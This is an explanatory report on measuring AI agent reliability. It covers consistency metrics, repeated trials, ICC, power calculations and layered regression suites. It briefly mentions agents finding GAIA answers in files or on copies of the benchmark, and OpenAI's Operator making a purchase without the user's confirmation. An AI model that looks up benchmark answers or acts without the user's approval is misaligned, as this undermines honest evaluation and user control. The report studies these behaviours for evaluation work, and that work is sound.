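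Reliability rose much less than accuracy over the two years. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But the two scales are hard to compare, because weak models already earn high consistency scores on tasks they always fail, which leaves less room for improvement. Across the tracker's agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. The gap between the lowest and highest scores is about 76% of the distance from the lowest to a perfect score for accuracy and 58% for reliability, a smaller difference than the raw ranges suggest.

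Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan raise a related doubt in *New Paper*, their post about the preprint. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but that doesn't have to mean progress is slow. A straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect linear progress, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

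The researchers also found that agents are more consistent in which actions they take than in the order they take them. On the tracker, the average score is about 0.84 for action frequencies and 0.70 for order. The formulas guarantee that the order score won't exceed the frequency score, so only the size of the gap is informative. This is because two trials with the same sequence of actions must have the same frequencies, and any difference in frequencies requires at least a proportionate number of edits to the sequence. The gap of 0.14 shows that agents reorder their steps, but it doesn't establish the particular weakness in planning that the researchers suggest.

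Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, and so varying more between trials. That is plausible, but two other factors could contribute. There are more tasks that smaller models fail in every trial, which raises their outcome consistency. Also, many of the larger models were reasoning models, which ran at their default settings, while most others ran at temperature zero.

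GAIA groups its tasks into three levels of difficulty. As tasks got harder, outcome consistency typically moved in one direction, rising for some models and falling for others. The middle level was therefore not usually the least consistent, though one might expect it to be, since an agent passes most easy tasks and fails most hard ones. Costs became less predictable on harder tasks for most models.

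*ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation problems, shows how consistency can rise as tasks get harder. Its researchers ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro three times on every task in Anthropic's Claude Code harness. The last column applies the Princeton formula to their counts:

| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed all 3 times | Mixed results | Failed all 3 times | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
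| Easy | 32 | 7 | 11 | 14 | 0.69 |
| Medium | 41 | 6 | 12 | 23 | 0.74 |
| Hard | 34 | 1 | 10 | 23 | 0.74 |

The agent passed 22% of the easy tasks on every attempt, but 3% of the hard ones. Its outcome consistency was still slightly higher on the hard tasks because it failed more of them on every attempt.

While auditing their harness, the Princeton researchers found that agents could find the GAIA answers in a file stored beside the questions or on websites hosting copies of the benchmark. An agent that looked up the answers would appear both accurate and consistent. The researchers blocked these routes for the final version.

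As of late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so its findings may not hold for later models. In the Thinkingbox results, GPT-6 Astra had far fewer tasks with mixed results than the older GPT-5.4, which suggests that consistency may have improved since.

### Where the variation starts

The Princeton metrics measure how much an agent varies, but they don't identify the step at which it varies. Three other studies compared trajectories in enough detail to do so.

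In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact's address and sending an email. Each model ran each task ten times, for a total of 1,140 trials. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Order consistency, calculated with Princeton's formula, averaged 0.87, which is higher than on the Princeton tracker. However, the tasks were short, and a short trajectory has fewer places to diverge.

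The agents varied more in what they put into each tool call. Yagubyan measured this by the share of inputs that two calls have in common. For example, two calls that create a meeting at the same date and time but with different titles share two of four distinct inputs, so they score 0.5. The average score was 0.69. Deliberately vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", averaged 0.52, while clear ones averaged 0.72. When two trials diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time, which is unsurprising because even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average.

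Combinations of model and task with an order consistency of at least 0.90 were correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for the rest. Yagubyan concludes that low order consistency could warn of failure in deployed agents, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. The evidence for this is moderate. The correlation was 0.32, and the grader required particular tools, so skipping one could lower both the consistency and correctness scores. Difficult tasks may also cause both inconsistency and failure.

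Variation in the inputs had no clear relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan calls it benign. That may be true of search queries and meeting titles, but assuming it about drug doses would be dangerous. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested two small open models on MedAgentBench, in which agents read patient records and order tests, drugs and referrals. Each model ran 50 tasks five times at each of two temperatures, for 1,000 trials in total. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, and its orders varied between trials in all 43. In 26 tasks, it placed an order in some trials and none in others. In 28, a code, recorded value, drug or dose differed between trials.

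In 22 of these 43 tasks, the benchmark gave the same verdict all five times even though the orders differed, so outcome consistency would be perfect on those tasks. The verdict was almost always a failure, and no agent in the study passed a task every time while changing the substance of its order. Bellibatlu and colleagues limit their claim to inconsistency in how agents fail. Stronger models might show much less of this. The differences between failures still matter in a hospital, because ordering the wrong drug has different consequences from ordering nothing.

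Some failures came from the benchmark's environment. The agents sometimes sent an order to the wrong address on the records server. When the researchers sent the same order to the right address and the wrong one, the server accepted the first and rejected the second. But the benchmark never forwards agents' orders to the server, and it reported success for either address, so the agent had no reason to try again.

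Bellibatlu and colleagues also had to decide when two orders are the same. They ignored differences in the label beside a medical code, such as "orthopaedic surgical referral" and "orthopedic surgery referral". Counting these differences would have raised the number of tasks where Llama changed the clinical content at the lower temperature from 0 to 10 of 21. Any measure of action consistency depends on choices like this, which someone who knows the work has to make.

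Their other useful contribution is pairwise disagreement, the share of pairs of trials in which the orders differ. Suppose an agent forgets an order in one trial out of ten. The chance of seeing both behaviours is 41% in five trials and 65% in ten, so the number of tasks counted as varying grows with the number of trials. The expected pairwise disagreement is 18% whether there are five trials or ten. Llama's pairwise disagreement was 33% at the lower temperature and 78% at the higher one.

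In the third study, *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) tested an agent in actual use, an Adobe assistant that answers questions about product documentation. They ran it ten times on each of 739 questions. The assistant decides what to search for and how many searches to run. It found the right page in 61.5% of trials. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of questions and in all ten trials for 50.9%, so the result varied between trials for 18.5% of questions. The researchers counted only one page per question as right, although another page may sometimes contain the answer, so these figures describe the search better than they describe the final answers.

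A language model then judged whether the answers in each pair of trials were equivalent. About a quarter of pairs, 8,092 in all, were not. Gupta and colleagues traced each of these pairs back to the first step where the trials differed:

| First difference | Share of differing pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches | 43.9% |
| Wording of the answer, after the same searches | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Number of steps | 12.2% |
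| Choice of tool or document collection | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common first difference within the first row was the number of searches the assistant launched at once in the first round, which accounted for 20.1% of differing pairs. For example, one question about administrator reports led to four searches in one trial and three in another. Setting the number of searches in advance might be a simple fix, but the researchers haven't tested it, and the first difference between two trials isn't necessarily what made the answers differ. This fix would also leave some serious errors, because in 185 pairs the assistant followed the same search procedure and then stated contradictory facts.

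### Grading the path or the result

People disagree about whether an agent should follow the same path every time. Auditors have good reasons to want repeatable steps, since one refund procedure is easier to approve than twenty, and a mistake is easier to undo if the agent always makes its changes in the same order. Rabanser and colleagues also argue that comparing trajectories can expose dangerous behaviour before release. Their example is OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without asking its user to confirm. Comparing trials would have revealed this problem only if Operator sometimes asked, because trajectories in which it never asked would have looked consistent.

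Anthropic, by contrast, advises grading the result, because agents find valid routes that designers did not foresee. A grader that accepts only one sequence of actions would mark these routes wrong, and training or tuning an agent against it would teach the agent to avoid them.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Anthropic's own refund example grades part of the agent's path by requiring an identity check. Rabanser and colleagues measure variation without calling any path wrong, and they accept that a team may leave trajectory consistency out of the overall score when flexibility is useful. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, take a middle position based on their work at Google. They test for a specific step in simple tasks, such as a web search when someone asks about today's weather. For complex tasks, they judge whether the agent solved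 the problem safely and don't require a fixed sequence of steps.

For the refund agent, it makes sense to fail any trial that skips the identity check or pays before making it, and to allow the other steps in any order. This rule catches trial 3 in the kettle example and ignores the harmless swap, while the order metric gets these two cases the wrong way round. However, designers can only write rules for mistakes they have thought of. To find other mistakes, developers can use low trajectory consistency scores to choose which trials to read, but a low score is a poor reason to fail an agent.

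### Whether better models make the metrics redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that working on accuracy alone is not enough, because accuracy guarantees consistency only when an agent succeeds every time, and agents are still far from that on realistic tasks. Two agents with similar but imperfect accuracy can need very different supervision, as GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 do on Thinkingbox.

A harder version of the objection is that 99% accuracy might be good enough even if the remaining errors are unpredictable. In their post, the researchers reply that high-stakes work without human review needs 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. That forecast could be wrong, and the objection is already partly right about outcome consistency, which cannot fall below 0.96 at 99% accuracy and so adds little information. The other metrics remain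 useful at that level. An agent that handles 10,000 refunds a day at 99% accuracy still gets 100 wrong, and the shop would want to know whether those customers received their refunds a day late or received someone else's money.

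## Repeated runs of GAIA and FRAMES: how many trials are enough

A tester who can run 500 trials could run 500 tasks once or 50 tasks ten times each. The better choice depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between tasks and how much from chance. To measure this, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran two agents, GPT-4o and GPT-5 with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 validation questions and on each of 50 questions chosen at random from the 824 in FRAMES. FRAMES questions require combining facts from several documents. A language model compared each answer with the correct one, and a query that timed out after two minutes counted as a failure.

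### Intraclass correlation

Intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks and not from differences between trials at the same task:

ICC = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²),

where σ_b² is the variance of the tasks' true success rates and σ_w² is the average variance between trials at one task. The ICC is 1 if some tasks always pass and the rest always fail, and 0 if every task has the same chance of success.

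Suppose the refund agent attempts four tasks four times each:

| Task | Results | Success rate | Variance between trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken kettle | pass, pass, pass, pass | 1 | 0 |
| Late parcel | pass, pass, pass, fail | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Unwanted renewal | fail, pass, fail, fail | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Disputed charge | fail, fail, fail, fail | 0 | 0 |

The variance between trials of the same task averages 0.125. The four success rates have a variance of 0.208, but some of that is due to chance, because even equally hard tasks would get different success rates in four trials. Subtracting the variance expected from chance, 0.125 / 4, leaves 0.177. The ICC is therefore 0.177 / (0.177 + 0.125), or 0.59.

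Mustahsan and colleagues skip the subtraction, so their formula would give 0.63 here. The error is negligible with 64 trials per task but large with two.

### What the repeated runs showed

The last column of this table is twice σ_w², calculated from the published variances:

| Questions | Agent | Accuracy | ICC | Chance that two trials disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | 16% |
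| GAIA level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | 11% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.66 | 12% |
| GAIA level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.75 | 13% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GAIA level 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| FRAMES | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| FRAMES | GPT-5 | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

On GAIA's hardest level, two GPT-5 trials at the same question disagreed about twice as often as two GPT-4o trials. Mustahsan and colleagues, who treat an ICC below 0.5 as poor, still conclude that GPT-5 was much more consistent. GPT-4o's ICC was low because the agent failed nearly every task, which left little variation between tasks. Princeton's outcome consistency depends only on σ_w², so it would rank GPT-4o as the more consistent agent.

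The researchers also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too. That is a poor rule, because a gain should be judged against the standard error of the difference, and an agent can become more accurate but less consistent, as GPT-5 seems to have done on FRAMES. The ICC is more useful for comparing agents with similar accuracy on the same tasks. At 73% accuracy, two trials of the same task disagree 13% of the time if the ICC is 0.66 and 28% of the time if it is 0.30.

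The other six models on FRAMES had ICCs between 0.62 and 0.71. Voice agents had much lower values in *EVA-Bench* (2026), where differences between scenarios accounted for 27% to 31% of the variation in task completion. Testers therefore have to measure the ICC on their own suite.

For that measurement, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend 8 to 16 trials per task for structured work and at least 32 for complex reasoning. They chose these numbers by checking how many trials it took for the estimate to stabilize. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 3, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two trials to 0.30 with 64. Most of that drop occurs because their formula leaves out the subtraction. On level 1, the uncorrected formula should give GPT-4o about 0.64 with two trials if the 64-trial result is right, and they got 0.65. With the correction, even a few trials give roughly the right value on average. The estimate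 is still noisy, but much of that noise comes from having few tasks (level 3 has only 26).

### More tasks before more trials

If an agent attempts n tasks m times each, the variance of its average score is

(σ_b² + σ_w²) / (nm) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC].

The factor in square brackets shows how much information the tester loses by repeating tasks instead of adding new ones. With an ICC of 0.7 and ten trials per task, the factor is 7.3, so 500 trials on 50 tasks give as much information as about 68 trials on separate tasks. Unlimited repeats of those 50 tasks would raise that to only 71. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using every available task before adding trials when estimating an agent's average on a broad range of work.

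The factor can invalidate a study's power calculation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used 36 tasks with 13 repeats, a number based on counting pairs of runs rather than tasks. The factor ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 across models and outcomes, so the original calculation no longer applied. At 12.4, 13 repeats of a task provide only slightly more information than a single run.

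Ignoring the factor makes results look too precise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) simulates 20 tasks with 20 trials each. Treating all 400 trials as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 points instead of 7.3. Mustahsan and colleagues print a formula that also treats trials as independent, although their published intervals do not. For GPT-4o on GAIA level 1, the formula would give a margin of ±1.4 points, while the published margin is ±8.7.

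These calculations treat the tasks as a sample of the work the agent might receive. Repeated trials do help if a company only wants to know how its agent performs on the suite, because it can then ignore the differences between tasks. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports two sessions in which a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks four times. The agent succeeded in 103 of 512 trials in one session and 97 in the other. Across all eight trials per task, it never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10. The standard deviation of a session's score was 1.01 percentage points, compared with 1.75 if all 512 trials had been independent with the same chance of success.

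### Detecting a fall from 80% to 77%

Suppose a company wants to know whether an update has lowered its agent's success rate from 80% to 77%. It wants to catch a real fall of this size 80% of the time (80% power), and accepts a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. If every trial uses a different task, the number of trials per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940.

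1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. A common shortcut uses the variance at a rate of 80% for both versions and gives about 2,800.

Few companies have 2,940 tasks, let alone a separate set for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks is cheaper because differences in difficulty largely cancel. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of tasks needed for this paired comparison as

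n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ².

Here δ is the difference to detect, K is the number of trials per task for each version, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the two versions' variances between trials. ω² measures how much the update's effect varies from task to task.

If the update affects every task about equally, ω² is close to zero and pairing multiplies the number of trials needed by 1 − ICC. With an ICC of 0.7, the company needs about 880 trials per version instead of 2,940, and 50 tasks with 18 trials each would be enough. A high ICC makes a paired comparison more precise, even though it makes repeats a poor way to estimate one agent's average.

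Updates often affect some tasks much more than others. Suppose this one breaks 3% of tasks completely and doesn't affect the rest. Then ω² is about 0.029, and the company needs at least 250 tasks, however often it repeats them, to show that performance has fallen across its customers' requests in general. But to detect drift, it often only needs to show that the agent has changed on the suite. It can then leave ω² out, and 880 trials per version are still enough.

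Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows that pairing and averaging over repeated answers make smaller differences between models detectable on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With neither, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance. Pairing alone lowers this to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Milletarì and Kundu report an even larger gain on Thinkingbox. They compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on 104 booking tasks. The score improved by 9.3 points with a standard error of 1.1, whereas combining the two models' separate errors would give about 4.8. But the published means and errors show that the 1.1 includes only variation between trials, so it applies to those 104 tasks, and the uncertainty about other booking work is larger.

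### What 50 tasks a day can detect

Suppose the company runs 50 trials a day and compares two periods of equal length. The agent passes about 80% of tasks, and the ICC is 0.7. The smallest falls it can detect with 80% power are roughly:

| Length of each period | New tasks every day | Same 50 tasks every day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 22 points | 12 points |
| 1 week | 8.5 points | 4.6 points |
| 30 days | 4.1 points | 2.2 points |

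The second column describes changes on those 50 tasks only. A daily run would catch a broken tool that makes a quarter of tasks fail. Detecting a three-point fall, about the size of a drop in Claude Code's test scores in spring 2026, would take 18 days of trials before the change and 18 days after it. With a long, stable record from before the change, about nine days of trials afterwards would be enough.

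The one-day figure for repeated tasks is optimistic, because a single trial per task doesn't measure the variation between trials. McNemar's test, a standard test for this situation, uses only the tasks whose verdict flipped. If five tasks flip and all get worse, chance would produce a result that lopsided 6% of the time, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six flips. On the 60 tasks in *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), six flips in the same direction change the score by ten points, and detecting a five-point improvement reliably would have taken 157 tasks. Liu and Han calculated that their 45 hard coding tasks could not give 80% power to detect a difference of any size between harnesses. Their larger set of 445 could detect differences of 3.7 to 5.2 points, depending on how often repeated runs disagreed.

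The tracker MarginLab runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, with 50 trials a change must reach 13.8 points to count as significant, with 350 it must reach 4.8 points, and with 1,400 it must reach 2.3 points. The tracker can reliably detect only falls larger than these thresholds, because a true fall of exactly 13.8 points would cross the 50-trial threshold only about half the time.

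Daily checks at the 5% significance level would also give a company about 18 false alarms a year from an agent that never changed. A stricter level prevents most of them but needs more data. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), correcting for 78 comparisons raised the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 2.80 to as much as 4.26, which requires up to 2.3 times as many tasks. *AgentAssay* (2026) reports a regression only if the fall is both statistically significant and larger than a minimum set in advance, so that a very large test doesn't raise an alarm over a fall too small to matter.

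### Single runs of SWE-bench

Coding benchmark scores vary between identical runs, which matters when researchers run each task only once. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues found a gap of up to six points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Two runs picked at random would usually be closer. The median standard deviation was 1.5 points, which implies a typical gap of about 1.7 points.

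Even so, many published improvements are only two or three points. At that standard deviation, detecting a two-point improvement takes nine full runs per agent, or 4,500 trials, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36 runs. The researchers' ten runs per agent were enough to detect differences of about two points, but not smaller ones.

A small difference between trials can decide the result. In two attempts to change Django's pagination code, Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. In one attempt, it then wrote "Let me search", looked inside a single file, and put its change in the wrong place. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory, and solved the task.

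A steady average can hide many such reversals. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six runs of GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, with scores between 17.3% and 18.7%. The agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

LayerLens' *The test your agent never took* gives a more recent example from the company's own records. Qwen3.7 Max scored 70.6% and 72.8% in two runs of SWE-bench Verified with the same harness. Between the runs, 21 tasks went from pass to fail and 32 from fail to pass, so 53 of the 500 tasks changed result. The model passed 66.4% of tasks both times and 77.0% at least once. The difference of 11 tasks between the runs is well within chance. If each of the 53 changes were equally likely to go either way, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in six.

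These counts imply an ICC of about 0.74, close to the GAIA values for GPT-5. LayerLens notes that timeouts or unreliable tests may have caused some of the flips. The cause matters when a company wants to know whether its agent is erratic, but not when it is planning a comparison, because noise from timeouts hides a real change just as noise from the model does.

LayerLens argues that a second run provides most of the information. Two runs do give a rough estimate of the ICC, but they miss many unstable tasks, so the actual number of unstable tasks was probably well above 53.

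### Pairwise agreement with an error bar

In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) propose a framework based on U-statistics, which are averages over all pairs (or larger groups) of observations. Practitioners can use it to put an error bar on pairwise agreement (one minus the pairwise disagreement used in the study of medical orders). The tester calculates agreement for each task, then averages over tasks to get the consistency score. The score's standard error is the standard deviation of agreement across tasks divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

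In the refund example, all six pairs agree for the kettle and disputed-charge tasks, and three of six agree for each of the other two. The score is 0.75, with a standard error of 0.14. Testers can calculate an error bar in the same way for any similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1, such as one that compares trajectories. Researchers often report such measures without error bars.

The accompanying significance test is less useful because it checks whether the agent is perfectly consistent, and a single disagreement already shows that it isn't. The theory also assumes that all tasks have the same underlying consistency, which is unrealistic when the agent always passes some tasks and passes others about half the time. The error bar doesn't require this assumption as long as the tasks are a random sample of the work.

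### Cost and precision

If a trial costs $2.50, detecting the fall from 80% to 77% would cost about $14,700 with new tasks for every trial and $4,400 with the same tasks for both versions. Detecting a one-point fall would cost about $38,000 even with the same tasks, because a difference one third the size takes about nine times as many trials. Most companies will have to accept that they can't detect falls of a point or less. The cheapest improvement is to compare results task by task in the analysis. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles repeated trials and calculates how many tasks a comparison needs.

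Lowering the temperature may not reduce the overall noise in a score. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model gets a question right whenever that chance was above one half and wrong whenever it was below. The variation between trials disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. Lowering the temperature also means testing the agent with different settings from the ones customers use.

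A better way to save money is to repeat the unstable tasks more often. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test items, 15 always passed, one always failed and 16 gave mixed results. Extra trials on those 16 would reduce the noise far more than extra trials on the others. The tester has to average each task's results before combining them, so that the unstable tasks don't count for more in the total. The stable tasks still need a trial or two in every round, because an update can make the agent fail a task it has always passed.

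## Anthropic's layered test suites: hard tasks that become regression tests

In its January 2026 guide, Anthropic recommends keeping two separate test suites. A *capability suite* contains tasks the agent often fails, which are useful for measuring improvement. A *regression suite* contains tasks the agent should nearly always pass, so failures can reveal that an update has broken something. As the agent masters capability tasks, developers move them to the regression suite.

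### Starting from real failures

The guide advises starting with 20 to 50 tasks based on real failures, which developers can find in their bug tracker and support queue. A suite this small can't detect a three-point drop, but changes made early in an agent's development usually have large effects.

Suppose a customer of the shop complains that the agent refunded the same kettle twice. To turn this into a task, a developer recreates the order records, writes the customer's request and defines success as exactly one refund. Anthropic considers a task clear enough if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt. The task description also has to mention everything the grader checks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, and the tests check only one folder, a good agent can fail.

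The developer then writes a reference solution, a known working result that passes every grader. This proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer, but it can miss other faults. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, found tasks in its own benchmark where the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. A reference solution would have exposed this mismatch only if it had reached the stated score exactly, because any higher score would have passed.

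The suite also needs cases where the tested behaviour should not occur. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple. A suite of only the first kind would reward a model for searching every time. Similarly, an agent tested only on valid refund requests could score 100% by refunding everyone.

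### Moving tasks into the regression suite

A capability suite should start with a low pass rate. Anthropic often builds features that barely work with current models, and running the suite on a new model shows which features have become practical. Without hard tasks, a company can miss an improvement. The code review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests asked for code in a single attempt and didn't capture the model's gains on longer tasks.

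The guide says that tasks with high pass rates can "graduate" to the regression suite, but it doesn't specify a pass rate or a number of trials. In a course for companies, Anthropic describes running such a suite every night and whenever someone edits the agent's instructions, and turning every production incident into a permanent test. In the course's example, a developer at an insurer shortens the instructions and deletes a line that forbids logging customers' data. The agent then logs a free-text note containing a name and phone number. The insurer's existing privacy script misses the note because it looks only for fields tagged as personal, but a test written for this danger catches it and blocks the edit.

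The edit is accepted only if every test passes. That rule is too strict for an agent with any randomness. If an agent passes each of 50 tasks 99% of the time, at least one task will fail in 39% of runs even though nothing has changed. Anthropic allows a lower threshold, but requiring only 48 passes out of 50 could let through an edit that makes one task fail every time. Rerunning the failed tasks is safer, since a task that failed by chance will usually pass the second time.

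### Monitoring, live experiments and human review

Both suites contain only situations someone thought to include. The guide therefore adds other checks and compares them to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another.

Production monitoring tracks errors and other measures in the live system. It might reveal that refunds to gift cards keep timing out, which no test task covered, but only after customers have had the problem. It also has no correct answers to check the agent's work against. In an A/B test, the shop gives the new version to some customers and the old version to others, then compares how many come back with the same complaint. This measures what customers experience, but it can take weeks, and it tests only changes the company makes itself, so it would miss a change by the model's provider that affected both groups equally.

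Human review is slower still. The guide suggests reading a sample of conversations every week and saving formal studies with trained raters for calibrating model graders or judging subjective work. Complaints and thumbs-down ratings reveal unexpected problems, though few users submit them and those who do rarely explain what went wrong. All of these checks can supply new tasks, and they matter because good test suites still miss problems, as Anthropic's did with Claude Code in spring 2026.

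### Four ways to set difficulty tiers

Many suites divide tasks into more than two groups. The simplest method is to ask each task's author how hard it is. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared difficulty labels with pass rates on command-line tasks. For ratings by the people who wrote the Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks, the correlation was −0.46, so tasks rated harder tended to have lower pass rates. For labels that language models assigned while generating tasks, the correlation was only −0.07 to −0.11. A task can also turn out harder than its author intended. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents on parts of web pages such as menus, therefore records the intended difficulty and then measures the finished page, including the size and spacing of the items the agent has to click.

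Counting steps is more objective, but the count depends on the agent's habits. On one set of tasks, Gemini took a median of eight turns, while the median task needed only one. Huang and colleagues measured how many turns each task needed by telling two models their turn limit and stopping them when they reached it. They define a task's *depth* as the lowest limit at which either model passed. An agent can put many independent commands into one turn, but it needs another turn whenever it has to read a result before deciding what to do. Deeper tasks had lower pass rates even among tasks with reference solutions of similar length (a correlation of −0.31). Once depth was known, the ordinary turn count added no information. However, depth can't be measured for tasks that neither model solves, and those are the tasks in a hard tier that most need sorting.

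Measuring a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs has the advantage that the measure stays fixed as agents improve. But people and agents find different things hard. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work on a computer desktop, counts a task as easy for people if it takes them under 30 minutes and hard if it takes over two hours. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76% were also hard for agents. Of the tasks that were easy for people, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the difference to the demands of reading a screen and interacting with it.

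The measured solve rate directly captures what a tester usually wants to know, but it changes whenever agents improve. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the best models exceeded the 80% limit the researchers had set for their first 52 problems. The researchers froze that tier as a reference and wrote 25 harder problems. Seven of the 14 models solved 22 to 25 of those, so the new tier couldn't rank the best models even on its first run.

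Solve rate also can't distinguish between tasks that agents always pass, but the number of output tokens they use can help. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) looked at the successful trial with the fewest output tokens for each task that an agent had solved. The median was 24,829 tokens for rarely solved tasks and 12,388 for tasks that agents solved more often.

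Solve rate is the right measure for deciding which tasks to move between suites, because a regression test is only useful if the agent normally passes it. A company that reports progress over several years also needs a label that stays the same, such as the time a task takes a human.

### A 100-task suite through two model releases

Suppose the shop has 40 regression tasks, 30 of middle difficulty and 30 hard ones. Its agent, built on model A, passes about 99%, 60% and 10% of trials in these tiers. For a given total number of trials, the overall average is most precise when the trials per task are proportional to the standard deviation of one trial, √(p(1 − p)). The standard deviations for the three tiers are 0.10, 0.49 and 0.30, a ratio of roughly 1 to 5 to 3. The shop runs each regression task twice, each middle task ten times and each hard task six times, for 560 trials. The standard error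 of its average is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 if it had spread the trials evenly across tasks.

The shop sets these rules in advance:

- It runs every new model on the unchanged suite before moving any task.
- A hard task moves to the middle tier if the new model passes at least three of six trials.
- A middle task moves to the regression tier if the model passes all ten trials and then twenty more.
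- If a regression task fails once, the shop runs it ten more times. Two or more further failures stop the release.
- The shop retires a task if its answer no longer fits the policy, its reference solution stops working, or another regression task tests the same rule. Tests based on past incidents stay as long as their answers are valid.
- A recent customer failure, with a reference solution, replaces each retired task.

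The twenty extra trials make it less likely that a task is promoted to the regression suite by luck. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass ten trials in a row 35% of the time, but thirty in a row only 4% of the time.

Model B does better in the middle and hard tiers. It passes twelve middle tasks ten times out of ten and keeps passing nine of those over the next twenty trials, so those nine become regression tests. The shop moves nine hard tasks to the middle tier. It retires nine regression tasks, one that depended on the old thirty-day refund window and eight near-duplicates. It also retires a hard task whose reference solution has stopped working and adds ten new hard tasks, so each tier is the same size as before when it tests model C.

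| Model and suite | Regression | Middle | Hard | All 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, first suite | 100% | 60% | 10% | 61% |
| Model B, first suite | 100% | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Model B, second suite | 100% | 71% | 10% | 64% |
| Model C, second suite | 96% | 86% | 28% | 73% |

Model B scores 73% on the old suite and 64% on the new one, where Model C scores 73%. C is nine points ahead on the same tasks, but a manager who saw only each model's release-day score would see 73% for both and conclude that C was no better. The shop can avoid this mistake by running the old model on every new version of the suite and never comparing tier scores across versions.

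The more urgent problem is that Model C failed two regression tasks. It passes one of them in all ten extra trials, so the shop ignores that failure. The other task, a refund to a gift card, failed in both original trials and fails in nine of the ten extra ones. Even though C has the better average, the shop holds the release until it has fixed the problem, then revises the suite again by the same rules.

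### Why an easy tier is worth keeping

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for keeping the regression tier even when an agent passes every trial in it. The benchmark, which Google published in November 2026, tests language models on single questions rather than agents on tasks, because the researchers wanted results that didn't depend on tools or a harness.

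The exam has 544 questions that most people can answer. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeats and variants. All five could get a correct answer in every family at least once in four attempts, so they were able to answer correctly but didn't do so reliably.

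The stricter measure also separated the models better. Their single-try scores were within two points of each other, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

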